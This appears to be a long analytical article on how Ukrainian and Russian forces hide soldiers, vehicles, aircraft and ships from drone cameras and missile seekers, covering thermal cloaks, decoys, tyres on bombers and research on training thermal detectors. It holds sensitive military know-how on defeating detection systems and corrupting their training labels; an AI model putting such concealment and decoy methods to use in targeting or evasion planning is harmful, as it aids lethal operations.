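Capes can also give soldiers away by looking colder than the ground around them. In late June 2025, three Russian soldiers crossed open ground at night in Donetsk Oblast under thermal blankets. When they heard a bomber drone from Ukraine's 59th Assault Brigade, they crouched and pulled the blankets tight. The blankets showed up on the drone's thermal camera as black shapes against the warmer ground, and the operator dropped grenades on the soldiers.

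Euromaidan Press attributes the black shapes to blankets that were cooler than the ground. If the blankets were shiny, as cheap ones usually are, reflection probably contributed too, and an hour in the shade wouldn't have helped because the foil would still have reflected the cold sky. The Ukrainian government's manual recommends foil blankets like those in first-aid kits because they reflect infrared radiation, but this can also make the wearer visible from above. Foil should work better beneath trees or low cloud, which are much closer to ground temperature than a clear sky is.

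Trench Art reports that Thin Line Defense Co. filmed a $400 blanket and a $4 one at night. The expensive one more or less blended in with trees and grass that still held the day's warmth, while the cheap foil showed up as a black square. The comparison covered only one setting, and a cold night or a different background could have changed the result.

Footage described in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s anti-drone cloaks are useless* (2025) showed Russian soldiers in the Lyman area clearly visible in their cloaks, some with their heads, arms or legs uncovered. Hamish de Bretton-Gordon, a former British Army colonel, said the contrast made the wearers easier to find than they would have been without cloaks. Ukrainian forces reportedly used similar suits to much better effect, according to the article. Their version weighs 2.5 kg and combines several layers of polymers, microfibre and fabric containing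 metal particles.

There is some evidence that Russian heat concealment works too. In January 2026 a Ukrainian drone killed a Russian soldier who was crossing open snow in daylight in what was apparently a $75 thermal poncho. He is barely visible in a brief shot from an attacking drone's thermal camera, according to Euromaidan Press' *A Russian soldier dressed as a penguin*. The crew may have found him with an ordinary camera first. If so, the poncho hid his heat but did not hide him from an ordinary camera in daylight. Soldiers in thermal cloaks also leave footprints. Compacted snow is warmer than loose snow, and Ukrainian operators have started to look for the trails.

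Claims of larger successes have weaker evidence. Thumkar's *Beating the Heat*, a blog post, relays a report that cloaked Russian troops slipped past thermal drones at night near Pokrovsk and ambushed Ukrainian soldiers. iHLS's *Ukrainian Military Introduces Thermal-Camouflage Poncho to Counter Infrared Surveillance* reports that a Ukrainian poncho shown in 2025 makes detection less likely at up to 100 metres in forest and up to 250 metres elsewhere. Concealment normally gets easier with distance, so an upper limit is odd, and these figures may be the distances at which the developer tested the poncho.

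Published footage probably exaggerates how often cloaks fail, because drone units mostly post their hits.

The observer in the June attack was a human operator, and none of the other reports describes a recognition model. A person notices a black square in a grey field at once because it looks out of place, but a detector trained on warm, upright human figures might give it a very low score. Some developers also train their detectors on inverted thermal pictures, which should help with a cold figure that still has a human outline, but not necessarily with a soldier crouching under a square blanket. A cloak could therefore fail to hide its wearer from a pilot but still prevent an automatic alert. This is an inference, which a drone unit could test in an evening with a few volunteers.

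### Nets and engines

A vehicle has much more heat to hide than a soldier. A diesel engine turns less than half of the energy in its fuel into motion, and the rest leaves as heat through the exhaust, the radiator and the hull. A crew can insulate the engine cover, mix the exhaust with cool air or direct it out of view of a drone overhead. These measures lower the peak temperature and spread the heat out, but a moving truck still releases that heat, and its tyres and brakes warm up too.

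Parking and letting the engine cool works better, if the crew has time. If an engine cover starts 60 °C warmer than its surroundings and the difference halves every hour, it is still about 2 °C warmer after five hours. The surveillance camera's data sheet assumes that same contrast for its advertised ranges. An insulating net can hide the warm cover sooner, but it should hang clear of the metal so that air can pass between them. A net that lies on a hot engine warms up, just as a cape does where it touches the body. The net's outer surface also needs an emissivity close to that of the surrounding plants or soil.

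This reasoning is based mostly on physics, because public accounts from the front contain much less information about such nets and engine shields than about cloaks, and the Dutch camouflage test used only ordinary photographs.

CSIS reports that the thermal camera on the American Skydio X10D drone, of which Ukraine has received about 1,000, measures temperature differences well enough for operators to judge whether a vehicle was recently active or has been abandoned. A cold engine may therefore protect a vehicle both by making it fainter in thermal video and by making it look abandoned. Some decoys contain heaters to make them look active.

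### Testing on pictures that contain no heat

Developers have far fewer labelled thermal pictures than ordinary ones, so some convert ordinary photographs into simulated thermal images. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, published in May 2026, did this with KIIT-MiTA, a set of 1,700 drone images with more than 4,100 labels in seven classes, including tanks, artillery and soldiers. The researchers made four versions of the set and trained a separate copy of a small YOLOv11 model on each.

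| Version | How the researchers made it | mAP at 0.5 overlap | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Removed the colour | 60.3 | 73.2% | 67.1% |
| "Thermal" | Removed the colour, stretched the contrast, applied a heat-style palette | 68.0 | 75.2% | 62.3% |
| "Night vision" | Removed the colour, raised brightness and contrast, added a green tint | 70.1 | 71.3% | 66.2% |
| Obscured | Added slight blur, light fog and small changes in contrast | 69.4 | 62.4% | 55.5% |

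The paper recommends night vision where accuracy matters most, but its images can't support that recommendation. In the "thermal" images, white cars look hot and dark cars look cold, whether or not their engines are running. The "night" images are tinted daylight photographs, so they lack the noise and deep shadows of real night images.

The palette adds no information either, because it only replaces each shade of grey with a colour. The 7.7-point lead of the "thermal" version over greyscale must come from something else, such as the contrast stretch, a starting model trained on colour images, or luck in a single training run. The foggy, blurred version also beat clean greyscale on mAP despite much worse precision and recall, which is another reason to distrust small differences here. Each model was trained and tested on the same kind of picture, so the study doesn't show how a detector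 trained by day would perform at night.

### Training on translated photographs

Photographs converted into thermal images can still be useful for training, provided that the test uses real thermal images. In September 2026, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues at TNO published such a test in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*. They trained image generators to turn colour photographs into plausible thermal images, using three collections of drone images in which every photograph has a matching thermal image.

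They then translated colour photographs from two other collections, Kust4K and VTUAV, and added the results, with the original boxes, to a detector's training set. That set already contained real thermal images from the first three collections. Kust4K resembles those three, while VTUAV differs more because its drones flew only 5 to 20 metres up. The team scored the detector on real thermal images from both new collections, using the strict mAP measure.

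| Added to the training set | Kust4K | VTUAV |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| Colour photographs | 57.1 | 30.1 |
| The same photographs in grey | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| Translated photographs, three versions of each | 60.1 | 38.4 |
| Grey photographs plus one translated version of each | 62.4 | 40.2 |
| Real thermal images | 67.5 | 52.3 |

On Kust4K, plain grey images recovered half of the gain from real thermal images, and translation on its own added less than a point. Eker and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit came from showing the detector new viewpoints, backgrounds and object sizes. Realistic heat mattered more on the less familiar VTUAV images, where translation beat grey by 4.7 points. Mixing grey and translated images recovered about 70% of the possible gain on Kust4K and 55% on VTUAV.

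Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator, made the translated pictures with an add-on that keeps the layout of the original photograph. Another generator, fine-tuned with LoRA, sometimes moved the vehicles while the boxes stayed in place. Training on its pictures lowered both scores by 4.5 points.

Matching pairs of photographs and thermal images are scarce, but CycleGAN, an older method, can learn from unmatched sets of each. It translates a photograph into a thermal image and back, and training penalises any difference between the result and the original photograph. According to *Synthetic Thermal Image Generation for Real-Time Animal Detection Under Low-Visibility Conditions* (2026), earlier researchers used CycleGAN images to improve a YOLOv8 detector's results on real infrared images. Either army could do the same with its separate archives of daytime and night-time video.

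A model that translates colour images into thermal ones can't recover heat that the photograph doesn't show. A truck that has just stopped looks the same in colour as one that has stood cold for a week, so the model bases the heat pattern on the vehicles in its training pairs. In the Dutch study, those came mostly from civilian traffic. Such a model would probably give a tank the heat pattern of a car or lorry, with the warm engine at the front, although most tanks have theirs at the back. To correct that, a developer would still need real thermal footage of tanks, both with their engines running and with them cold.

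## Inflatable and wooden decoys

Decoys are dummies that resemble real targets. Armies use them to make the enemy attack the wrong thing, and use nets, smoke and heat cloaks to hide the real targets. Russia has fired some expensive weapons at Ukrainian decoys. In the documented cases, people appear to have chosen the targets, so these strikes are weak evidence of how well decoys work against recognition software.

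Finabel (2025), a European organisation for cooperation between armies, quotes a US definition that separates deceiving surveillance devices from misleading the enemy's evaluation of what they record. A plywood howitzer could deceive a detector into giving it a high score without misleading an analyst, who might reject it because no path leads to it.

### Makers and costs

Volunteers made some of the first Ukrainian decoys. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024), Mykhailo Roman, who coordinates a group in the western region of Zakarpattia, describes building dummy launchers for the Stugna anti-tank missile from metal, wood and plastic drainpipes. The first cost about $78 to $104 each, and later ones about $26. The group sent up to 200 to the front.

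Metinvest, a Ukrainian steel and mining company, had delivered about 250 dummy guns and radars by September 2023. Its workers look up pictures of the real equipment online and use plywood stencils to carve parts from foam blocks, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Metinvest. The parts are light enough for soldiers to carry and assemble in the field. The Irish Times (2023) reports that a dummy D-20 howitzer takes four days to build, an American M777 howitzer 14 days and the most complicated radar about a month. Each decoy costs between a few hundred and a few thousand euros.

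Inflatable decoys can cost much more, but they are quick to set up. The Czech company Inflatech makes up to 50 a month, at up to $100,000 each, according to Business Insider's *Inflatable tanks are being used on battlefields in Ukraine*. Four soldiers can set one up in 10 minutes. Fiorenza (2023) reported for the defence publisher Janes that Ukraine was receiving inflatable Leopard 2A4 tanks, which weigh 44 kg. Two months earlier, Inflatech had declined to confirm that its decoys were going to Ukraine, according to Reuters' *Czech company sees boom in market for inflatable dummy tanks, HIMARS*.

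Russia gets most of its inflatables from China. Brüggmann (2026), in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg*, reports that Russia imported about €110 million worth of dummy aircraft, tanks, air defence systems, guns and rocket launchers. The trade-data company Import Genius inferred from the customs code that these were plastic sheeting rather than steel weapons. The prices of individual dummies aren't public, but €110 million would buy 1,100 at €100,000 each or 11,000 at €10,000 each. Russian troops have also used wooden dummies, according to Ukrainian military reports cited in Euromaidan Press' *Masters of illusion* (2024).

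### Strikes on decoys, and who chose the targets

In 2022, wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, drew at least 10 Kalibr cruise missiles. Russian drones had filmed the dummies and sent their locations to warships in the Black Sea. Estimates of a Kalibr's price range from $1 million to $6.5 million. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles* attributes the missile count to a senior Ukrainian official who spoke to The Washington Post. The account doesn't mention recognition software, and people presumably decided to launch the missiles.

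In some cases, video may not have been the main source of information. Ukrainska Pravda describes a HIMARS replica that a Ukrainian company built on a truck. A crew drove it around while a team in another vehicle looked for people reporting its movements to the Russians. The Russians could have targeted that truck with a missile using only an informant's reports.

A Lancet loitering munition, which costs about $35,000, hit an elaborate dummy of a Su-25 attack aircraft at a Ukrainian airbase, according to The War Zone's *Ukrainian Su-25 Struck By Lancet Drone Was An Elaborate Decoy*. Lancets normally have a human operator. At long range, this one would have needed either fixed coordinates or a relay for the operator's signal, possibly from an Orlan reconnaissance drone. In either case, a person would have chosen the target.

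It is less clear who chose the target in two other Russian strikes, though there is no sign that software did. One hit a dummy P-18 Malakhit radar 55 km behind the front, and Russia presented it in a video as a valuable kill, according to Militarnyi's *Invaders spend precision ammunition on Ukrainian weapon mock-ups*. Army Recognition reports the other strike, on an inflatable M270 rocket launcher made by Inflatech.

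A hit on a decoy doesn't prove that it deceived anyone. *Без права на ошибку* (Kolesnikov, 2026), an article in the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, describes a drone unit near Krynky, in Kherson Oblast, that leaves known Ukrainian decoys until last. New operators practise on them, typically with captured drones. If they have found no real target by the time the battery runs low, they attack a decoy. Footage of such a strike could make the decoy look successful, although the attackers knew what they were hitting and spent almost nothing.

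### What a decoy has to imitate

To fool a detector, a decoy needs roughly the right outline, proportions and surface texture, and the right heat pattern if the camera is thermal. How much detail it needs depends on the camera's resolution. According to Fiorenza, Inflatech gives the "granularity" of its decoys, presumably the smallest detail they reproduce, as 0.2 metres in visible light and 0.6 metres in infrared.

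Those figures seem adequate for many drone cameras. One pixel of a 120-degree, 640-pixel FPV camera covers 0.2 metres at about 60 metres, and one pixel of a 32-degree thermal camera with the same pixel count covers 0.6 metres at about 690 metres. From farther away, these cameras couldn't resolve most of the details that the decoy leaves out, though a reconnaissance drone with a zoom lens could.

An analyst can also check whether the object behaves like a real weapon and whether its surroundings make sense. According to Kolesnikov, the Russian unit at Krynky looks for footpaths, the warm plume of a generator, the glint of a tablet screen in night optics and drones taking off. It strikes when several of these signs appear in the same place. Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy West Point, describes signs that could give away a dummy Patriot air defence battery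 after a strike, including the wrong generator on a launcher, missiles that seem to be made of wood and a crew member calmly driving a tow truck to the destroyed radar.

| Sign | Available in a single frame? | How a crew can fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Outline and proportions | Yes | Copy the dimensions from photographs |
| Surface texture | Yes, from close up | Add paint, printed fabric or real parts |
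| Heat | Yes, with a thermal camera | Add metal or a heater |
| Tracks and footpaths | Yes, but mostly outside the object's box | Drive and walk around the site |
| Plausible position | Partly, since it also takes knowledge of tactics | Choose a site that a real battery would use |
| Crew activity | A little | Send soldiers or set up mannequins |
| Movement over hours or days | No | Move the decoy regularly |

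A howitzer that hasn't moved or fired for a week may be a decoy, but a detector that judges single frames can't use that sign and gives it much the same score every day. The detector could learn to look for tracks on the ground, but its training rewards drawing the right box around a vehicle and naming it correctly, and in most training pictures the vehicle's shape is enough for both.

Software could use more of the listed signs of a decoy if it compared footage from separate flights. A program that stored each detection with its location could warn an analyst about a "tank" that had stood in the same field for ten days without leaving a track. This would work better for reconnaissance drones than for strike drones, which may see their targets for only a few seconds.

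Reports differ on how easily people can spot a decoy. Business Insider says drone operators can tell a fake tank from a real one fairly easily. But after Russian troops captured a dummy Sentinel radar near Avdiivka in 2024, pro-war Russian channels wrote that it was hard to recognise as a fake even from the ground. Both could be accurate, because decoys and the cameras that film them vary a lot in quality.

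### Heated decoys

Plywood alone has the wrong heat signature, so Metinvest (2023) adds metal to its decoys. The metal should warm in the sun and cool at night more like a real gun, but it can't reproduce the heat of an engine that has just been running. Inflatable decoys also have a thin skin that stores very little heat, so their temperature can change within minutes when a cloud passes, while thick armour takes much longer.

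Some makers therefore add a heat source. Inflatech's decoy HIMARS includes a heat generator, according to Reuters, and Army Recognition describes a built-in system that reproduces the real vehicle's infrared signature. Brüggmann reports that the dummies Russia uses can now also imitate heat and radio emissions.

Heating a decoy takes little power. In still air, a surface loses roughly 10 watts per square metre for every degree it is warmer than its surroundings. Keeping a decoy's two-square-metre engine cover 20 °C warmer would therefore take about 400 watts, which a small portable generator can supply. Wind would increase the power needed.

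It is harder to make a decoy's heat change like that of a vehicle that drives, parks and cools. A heater running at the same setting all night under a decoy tank that never moves should make an analyst suspicious, but it wouldn't lower the score from a single-frame detector.

A decoy without a heater can still pass for a parked vehicle with a cold engine. The heater mainly makes the decoy look active, and therefore a more urgent target. No public test compares how often detectors misclassify heated and unheated decoys as real vehicles.

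### Decoys beside real weapons

Both armies use decoys to draw attention away from real equipment nearby. In Defense Express' *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*, published on 2 December 2026, Oleksii Falin of Ukraine's 42nd Brigade explains how the Russians do it. After a Russian gun fires, Ukrainian drone operators search for it, and the first thing they find may be a dummy in plain view, while the real weapon is well hidden close by.

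The brigade found a dummy of a mobile launcher called Kozerog in such a position. In another case, Russian troops had camouflaged a damaged tank to look like the one that had been firing. The working tank was in a separate shelter nearby, under much better camouflage.

Placing an exposed dummy near a hidden gun relies on people ending their search once they find a plausible target. A detector on a server could still report the real gun after finding the dummy. A drone that selects its own target is more vulnerable. If it attacks whatever has the highest confidence score, it will choose an exposed dummy scored at 0.8 over a real howitzer under a net scored at 0.3. Whether any drone in Ukraine uses such a simple rule is not public.

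Ukraine has considered using decoys systematically. Oleksandr Kamyshin, then minister of strategic industries, told Ukrainska Pravda that protecting a batch of Archer howitzers might take nine dummies: three inflatable, three plywood and three high-precision. The cheap ones only have to look real on camera from a distance. An enemy who flies closer and recognizes them as fakes may then be more likely to mistake the high-precision ones for real howitzers.

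### How decoys lower precision

Suppose a detector finds 70 of 100 real vehicles and reports 60% of decoys as real. The 60% is an assumption, because nobody has published a measured rate. With 40 decoys in the area, the detector raises 24 false alarms, so 70 of its 94 reports are correct, a precision of 74%. With 200 decoys, it raises 120 false alarms and its precision falls to 37%.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. The table below repeats the calculation for better detectors, still assuming they find 70 of the 100 real vehicles and raise no false alarms over empty ground.

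| Decoys in the area | Precision if it accepts 60% of decoys | If it accepts 30% | If it accepts 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 74% | 85% | 95% |
| 200 | 37% | 54% | 78% |

Recall is 70% in every case, so the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence could report the same detection rate for Avengers whether the Russians had put out 40 decoys or 200.

Raising the confidence threshold is less useful against decoys than against other false alarms. A bush that resembles a truck usually gets a lower score than a real truck, so a higher threshold removes more bushes than trucks. A good decoy scores about as high as a real vehicle. If a higher threshold halved the reports of both, the detector in the example with 200 decoys would find 35 real vehicles and raise 60 false alarms. Its precision would still be 37%.

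The detector's precision is likely to be lowest around the most valuable weapons, because armies have the most reason to copy them. Kamyshin spoke of offering allies a real HIMARS with three dummies to protect it. At the same assumed rates, only 28% of the detector's reports from such a group would be of the real launcher.

A maker of decoys for the Ukrainian army told Ukrainska Pravda that, according to military experts, proper use of dummies can reduce equipment losses by 30 to 50%. The maker did not explain how the experts reached that figure. It also applies to decoys in general, against missiles, artillery and human drone pilots, so it can't be used to estimate how often software mistakes decoys for real equipment.

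### Does AI see through decoys?

CSIS credits AI with countering decoys, while Breaking Defense wrote in 2024 that machine vision was easier to deceive than people. Neither supports its claim with a test.

Édouard Maurin served in a command post at Pokrovsk and later founded the decoy company Fog Defence. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) argues that armies should direct deception at the enemy's whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, as well as at the commander. But he calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". This admission deserves some weight because it goes against his commercial interest in decoys.

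Maurin did observe a human reaction to deception. In January 2025 he made a fake radio call, pretending to be in a trench whose status his unit didn't know. Two minutes later a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker with what appeared to be a prisoner to check the trench. The Russians had been listening, and their response revealed that they held the position. His other main example, Russia's use of cheap unarmed drones that resemble armed ones on radar, doesn't involve video recognition.

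Maurin proposes two tests of a decoy's worth: whether the enemy spends more on attacking it than the deceiver spent on making it, and whether it gives the deceiver more freedom to act. The wooden HIMARS clearly passed the first test. An army can apply both tests without knowing whether a decoy fooled a person or a program, so they don't help settle this dispute.

Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) is the most direct report of decoys aimed at software. In November 2026, Russian forces put mannequins in military gear at fake positions along roads in occupied territory to imitate the mobile teams that shoot down drones. Analysts at the Telegram channel Exilenova+ thought this was probably an attempt to counter drones that find and attack targets on their own.

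That is a guess about Russian intentions, and there is no report of a drone attacking one of the mannequins. The idea is still sound, because a mannequin has a human outline and a single frame can't show that it never moves. It would look much less like a person on a thermal camera at night, unless the Russians heated it. The positions might equally well be meant to fool human pilots, who had been hunting these teams since at least May.

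No test has settled the question, but a detector trained only on real vehicles would probably mistake a good decoy for one, because it was not trained to tell them apart. A detector also trained on decoys could distinguish them better than a hurried pilot, at least for designs in its training data.

### Turning known decoys into training examples

Once an army has confirmed that an object is a dummy, its developers can label the pictures "decoy" and retrain the detector. Maurin expects a new decoy to work during a period of "first exposure", until a system trained on confirmed examples labels it as a fake. He adds that neither the initial success nor the later detection is automatic.

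*Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) tested the same remedy on construction machines. Its excavator detector often marked similar-looking ground graders as excavators. The researchers retrained the classifier with separate classes for excavators, graders and other false detections. Precision rose from 81% to 91%, and accuracy from 89% to 95%.

Decoys are harder to tell from real equipment than graders are from excavators, because decoys are designed to look real. Suppose 100 real tanks and 200 dummies look identical in the video. Even with perfect labels, a single-frame model can do no better than give each one a one-in-three chance of being real, so it has to accept all 300 or reject all 300.

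How an army makes its decoys probably affects how long they can keep fooling retrained detectors. Factory-made inflatables may share the same seams, folds and printed camouflage, so a detector trained on one could recognise the rest. Volunteers' wooden guns vary more and are cheap enough to redesign often, and the other side has to collect and label new pictures after each redesign.

Decoys can cause labeling errors in a detector's training data. Ukrainska Pravda cites a French military journal's requirements for modern decoys, which include a mechanism that simulates an explosion and fire after a hit. If this fools the attackers, they may record the hit as a destroyed tank and add the footage to their training data as an example of a real one. The detector would then become more likely to mistake that type of decoy for a real tank.

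Russian strike claims suggest that decoys could be mislabelled as real weapons in training data. A US diplomat said that Russia had claimed to have hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent. In a Washington Post report reprinted by the Press Herald, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War said that Russian forces may have been overstating the damage after hitting decoys. The army's internal records may differ from its public claims, but a developer who took labels from those claims could train a model to identify wooden decoys as real launchers.

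### What a rejected decoy still costs the enemy

Maurin suggests that a decoy that fails to draw a missile will still take up some of the analysts' attention or the classifier's capacity before they reject it, although he calls this a hypothesis too. If an analyst needs two minutes to check each false alarm, the 24 in the first example would take 48 minutes and the 120 in the second would take four hours.

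Decoys add little work for detection software, which processes every frame whether or not there is a decoy in it. They mainly take up operators' time, because someone has to send a drone closer or keep it circling for a second look. Talanov, who makes inflatable decoys, told UNITED24 Media that doubt slows operators down even when they correctly suspect a fake, especially if the decoys keep moving as real units would.

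Decoys can also harm the side that uses them by drawing extra attention. The anonymous maker told Ukrainska Pravda that careless use leads the enemy to scout more thoroughly instead of firing at the dummies. This closer search may find any real guns nearby.

The Russian unit at Krynky attacks known decoys last, so a real howitzer that secretly replaced a dummy might be safer there for a while than under a net somewhere else. A detector trained to reject that kind of dummy could also reject the real howitzer. This protection would probably end when the howitzer fired.

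## Tyres on bombers and painted aircraft and ships

Russia has also tried to make real aircraft look less like aircraft. In late August 2023, satellite images showed odd coverings on bombers at Engels-2, an airbase about 480 km from the Ukrainian border. Sharper images showed tyres on at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 bombers, according to The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*. The tyres lay along the top of the fuselage and, on some of the Tu-95s, partway down the wings.

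The practice soon spread. That September, the Russian Telegram channel Fighterbomber posted a photograph of a Su-34 strike aircraft covered in tyres. TWZ's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* matched the photograph to a parking spot at an airbase near Voronezh. DroneXL, citing The Barents Observer, reports that images from August 2024 show Tu-95MS bombers with up to 20 tyres on each wing at Olenya, an Arctic base about 1,900 km from Ukraine.

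### Why put tyres on a bomber?

Fighterbomber called the tyres a quick measure for aircraft without shelters but didn't explain how they would help. The tyres might stop fragments or keep a small drone's charge away from the aircraft's skin. TWZ thinks the tyres are highly unlikely to protect against drones, because they leave most of the aircraft exposed and burn easily.

The tyres also change the aircraft's heat signature. Thick rubber warms and cools more slowly than thin metal, so tyres on an empty wing would often appear as warm or cold spots in a thermal image. This might confuse software that expects a particular heat pattern, though it wouldn't hide a bomber with a 50-metre wingspan from a person. TWZ therefore thinks the tyres are most likely meant to counter missiles that use image matching.

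Its main evidence is that the tyres appeared days after Ukraine first used a land-attack version of its Neptune missile, on 23 August 2023. No tyres had appeared when Ukrainian drones attacked Engels earlier. A Ukrainian official told TWZ that the missile flies to the target area by GPS, then uses an infrared camera to search for an object that matches a preloaded image.

However, the Neptune's claimed range was about 400 km, too short to reach Engels without modification, and Olenya was much farther away. Ukraine also had Storm Shadow and SCALP missiles with similar seekers, but its allies didn't allow it to fire them into Russia. Russia may have been preparing for future weapons, or some commanders may have copied the idea without knowing its purpose.

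### What Schuyler Moore said

Reports about the tyres often cite Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. In a panel discussion on 13 September 2024, transcribed in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), Moore said that if you put tyres on the wings of a plane seen from above, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

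Moore called this a "classic unclassified example" and didn't name a country, a weapon or a model, or give an error rate. Moore used the example to argue that military users should be able to label new pictures and retrain a model themselves, because if that takes six months, the enemy can respond the next day by putting something else on the wings.

TWZ's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presented Moore's remark as US military confirmation of its theory. It also inserted "with the tires" in brackets into a later quotation about an adversary changing how things look. Moore very probably had the Russian bombers in mind, but the remark was about models that users can retrain, whereas an image-matching missile compares its view with a stored picture. Moore also didn't say why Russia used the tyres.

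Moore may have seen classified test results, so the claim deserves some weight. But it is an expert's general statement about computer vision, not a measured result against a Ukrainian weapon.

### How image matching works

Mission planners start with a picture of the target, perhaps from a satellite, and adapt it to the direction and height from which the missile will approach. Near the target, the missile's software shifts, turns and resizes the stored picture, scoring how closely each alignment matches the camera view. If the best score passes a threshold, the missile steers towards the aim point marked in the stored picture. If no score passes, missiles of this kind generally abort the attack, according to TWZ.

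The formulas in real missiles are secret, but a common textbook score is normalised correlation:

r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Cᵢ − C̄) / √[Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² × Σ(Cᵢ − C̄)²]

Sᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the stored picture, Cᵢ is the brightness of the matching pixel in the camera view, and S̄ and C̄ are their averages. Subtracting the averages removes overall differences in brightness, and the division removes overall differences in contrast. A perfect match scores 1, unrelated pictures score about 0, and a picture compared with its own negative scores −1.

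Suppose a bomber fills 30% of the stored thermal picture and looks 2 °C cooler than the concrete around it. If the camera view is identical to the stored picture, the score is 1. The table shows how tyres would lower the score, depending on how much of the aircraft they cover and how warm they are.

| Share of aircraft covered | Score if tyres match the concrete | Score if tyres are 6 °C warmer than the concrete |
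|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| 30% | 0.79 | −0.09 |

Forty car tyres, each 65 cm across, would cover about 13 square metres, or roughly 3% of a Tu-95 seen from above. If they only hid parts of the wings, they would hardly affect the match score. They would lower it much more if the wings looked brighter than the concrete and the tyres much darker, or the reverse. In that case, a missile with a threshold of 0.7 would still accept the bomber as a match at 3% coverage but reject it at 10%.

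These scores assume that the camera can resolve individual tyres. If each pixel covers two metres by two metres, a pixel containing one warm tyre still looks about 1.3 °C cooler than the concrete. If the tyres are also spread evenly, most of the wing keeps the expected pattern with slightly less contrast, which doesn't affect the formula's score. The tyres might therefore do little until the missile is close.

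Some matching software compares edges instead of brightness, partly because a wing may be cooler than the concrete in the morning and warmer in the afternoon. Tyres could interfere more with edge matching, because forty of them add about 80 metres of edges to an aircraft with a roughly 200-metre outline.

The attacker can respond by storing a newer picture that shows the tyres. But ground crews have to take the tyres off before each flight and put them back afterwards, so the pattern changes. The tyres on two A-50 radar planes appeared to be in different positions in a satellite image from 3 May 2025 than in drone video from 1 June, according to The Aviationist's *Ukrainian FPV Drone Strike Hits Russia’s Rare and Vital A-50U* (2025).

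Planners could also store a picture of the whole parking area, with its taxiways and buildings. Tyres on one bomber would change only a small part of that picture, and the missile could aim at the parking spot without recognising the aircraft. This works only if the bomber is still there when the missile arrives.

### Why a learned detector might fail

A learned detector relies on features learned from its training images rather than a picture of a particular bomber. If nearly all of those images showed clean wings, tyres create a distribution shift, meaning the aircraft no longer looks like the training examples. Rows of dark rings might resemble a scrapyard more than a wing, and the detector's confidence score could fall below the threshold even though a person can easily see the aircraft's outline.

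The tyres wouldn't need to be particularly hot or cold to have this effect in ordinary video. But they might barely affect a detector that relies mostly on overall shape. Nobody seems to have published a test of the same detector on bombers with and without tyres. Such a test would be fairly easy, because satellite images of both exist, and the image-editing method from the Dutch camouflage study could probably add tyres to ordinary photographs.

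Retraining a detector should also stay effective for longer than replacing the stored picture in an image-matching missile. A detector trained on many arrangements of tyres could learn to ignore them wherever the crew puts them, while the missile may need a new picture each time the tyres move.

### Painted bombers and dark ships

Russia has also painted silhouettes of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels. A satellite image published by TWZ shows them alongside a real Tu-95 with tyres on top. The two measures could reinforce each other against a missile that carries a stored image of a bomber without tyres, because the painted silhouette might match that image better than the real aircraft does.

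A flat silhouette is most convincing from directly above, because from a low angle it has no visible fuselage or tail. It also casts no shadow. In sunlight, dark paint may appear warmer than bare concrete in a thermal image, but the difference could disappear at night. At a naval base, Russia added a fake sail (the tower on top of a submarine) to a submarine silhouette, which would give the decoy some height.

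In 2023, Russia's Black Sea Fleet painted the ends of some warships dark. TWZ noticed the new paint around the time Ukraine began using Storm Shadow and thinks it was probably meant to counter the missile's target recognition. If the dark sections blend into the sea, a 125-metre frigate with 20 metres painted at each end looks only 85 metres long, so its outline no longer matches a stored picture of the whole ship.

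Ordinary black paint gets hotter in sunlight, though, so it could make the ends more visible to an infrared seeker, which measures heat. TWZ writes that the paint was made to suppress infrared but gives no measurements. Russian troops later painted zebra stripes on trucks, also to break up a familiar shape.

### Tyre-covered aircraft in Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) launched 117 FPV drones from trucks near Russian airbases. They reached four bases, including Olenya, but the attack on a fifth failed. Many of the aircraft in the SBU's video have tyres on them, according to the BBC's *How satellite images show scale of Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers*. The video cuts out before each explosion, so confirming the damage requires other evidence, such as satellite images.

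The evidence varies across three examples. *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web* (Hancock, 2025) describes the An-12 and the A-50s, and *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (Newdick, 2025) shows the Tu-22M3.

| Aircraft in the video | Covering | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An-12 transport at Olenya | Tyres on the wings | Satellite images indicate that it was destroyed |
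| Two A-50 radar planes at Ivanovo | Tyres on one, apparently sandbags on the other | Drones landed on their radar domes, but early satellite images confirmed no damage |
| Tu-22M3 bomber | Tyres and rubber matting on the wings | Unclear for this particular aircraft |

The An-12 is the clearest case of a tyre-covered aircraft that a drone reached and probably destroyed. Several tyre-covered bombers may also have burned, but confirming that would require matching each one in the video to a wreck in the satellite images.

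The total losses are also disputed. The Security Service of Ukraine reported 41 aircraft hit in *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'*, but described all 41 as destroyed in *June 1, 2025*. The BBC found 12 damaged or destroyed aircraft in satellite images of two bases. Newdick counted at least ten destroyed bombers, and probably 11. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* later reported 15 destroyed aircraft confirmed by satellite. Newdick notes that some observers apparently mistook tyres for scorch marks, so the tyres may have made damage harder to count.

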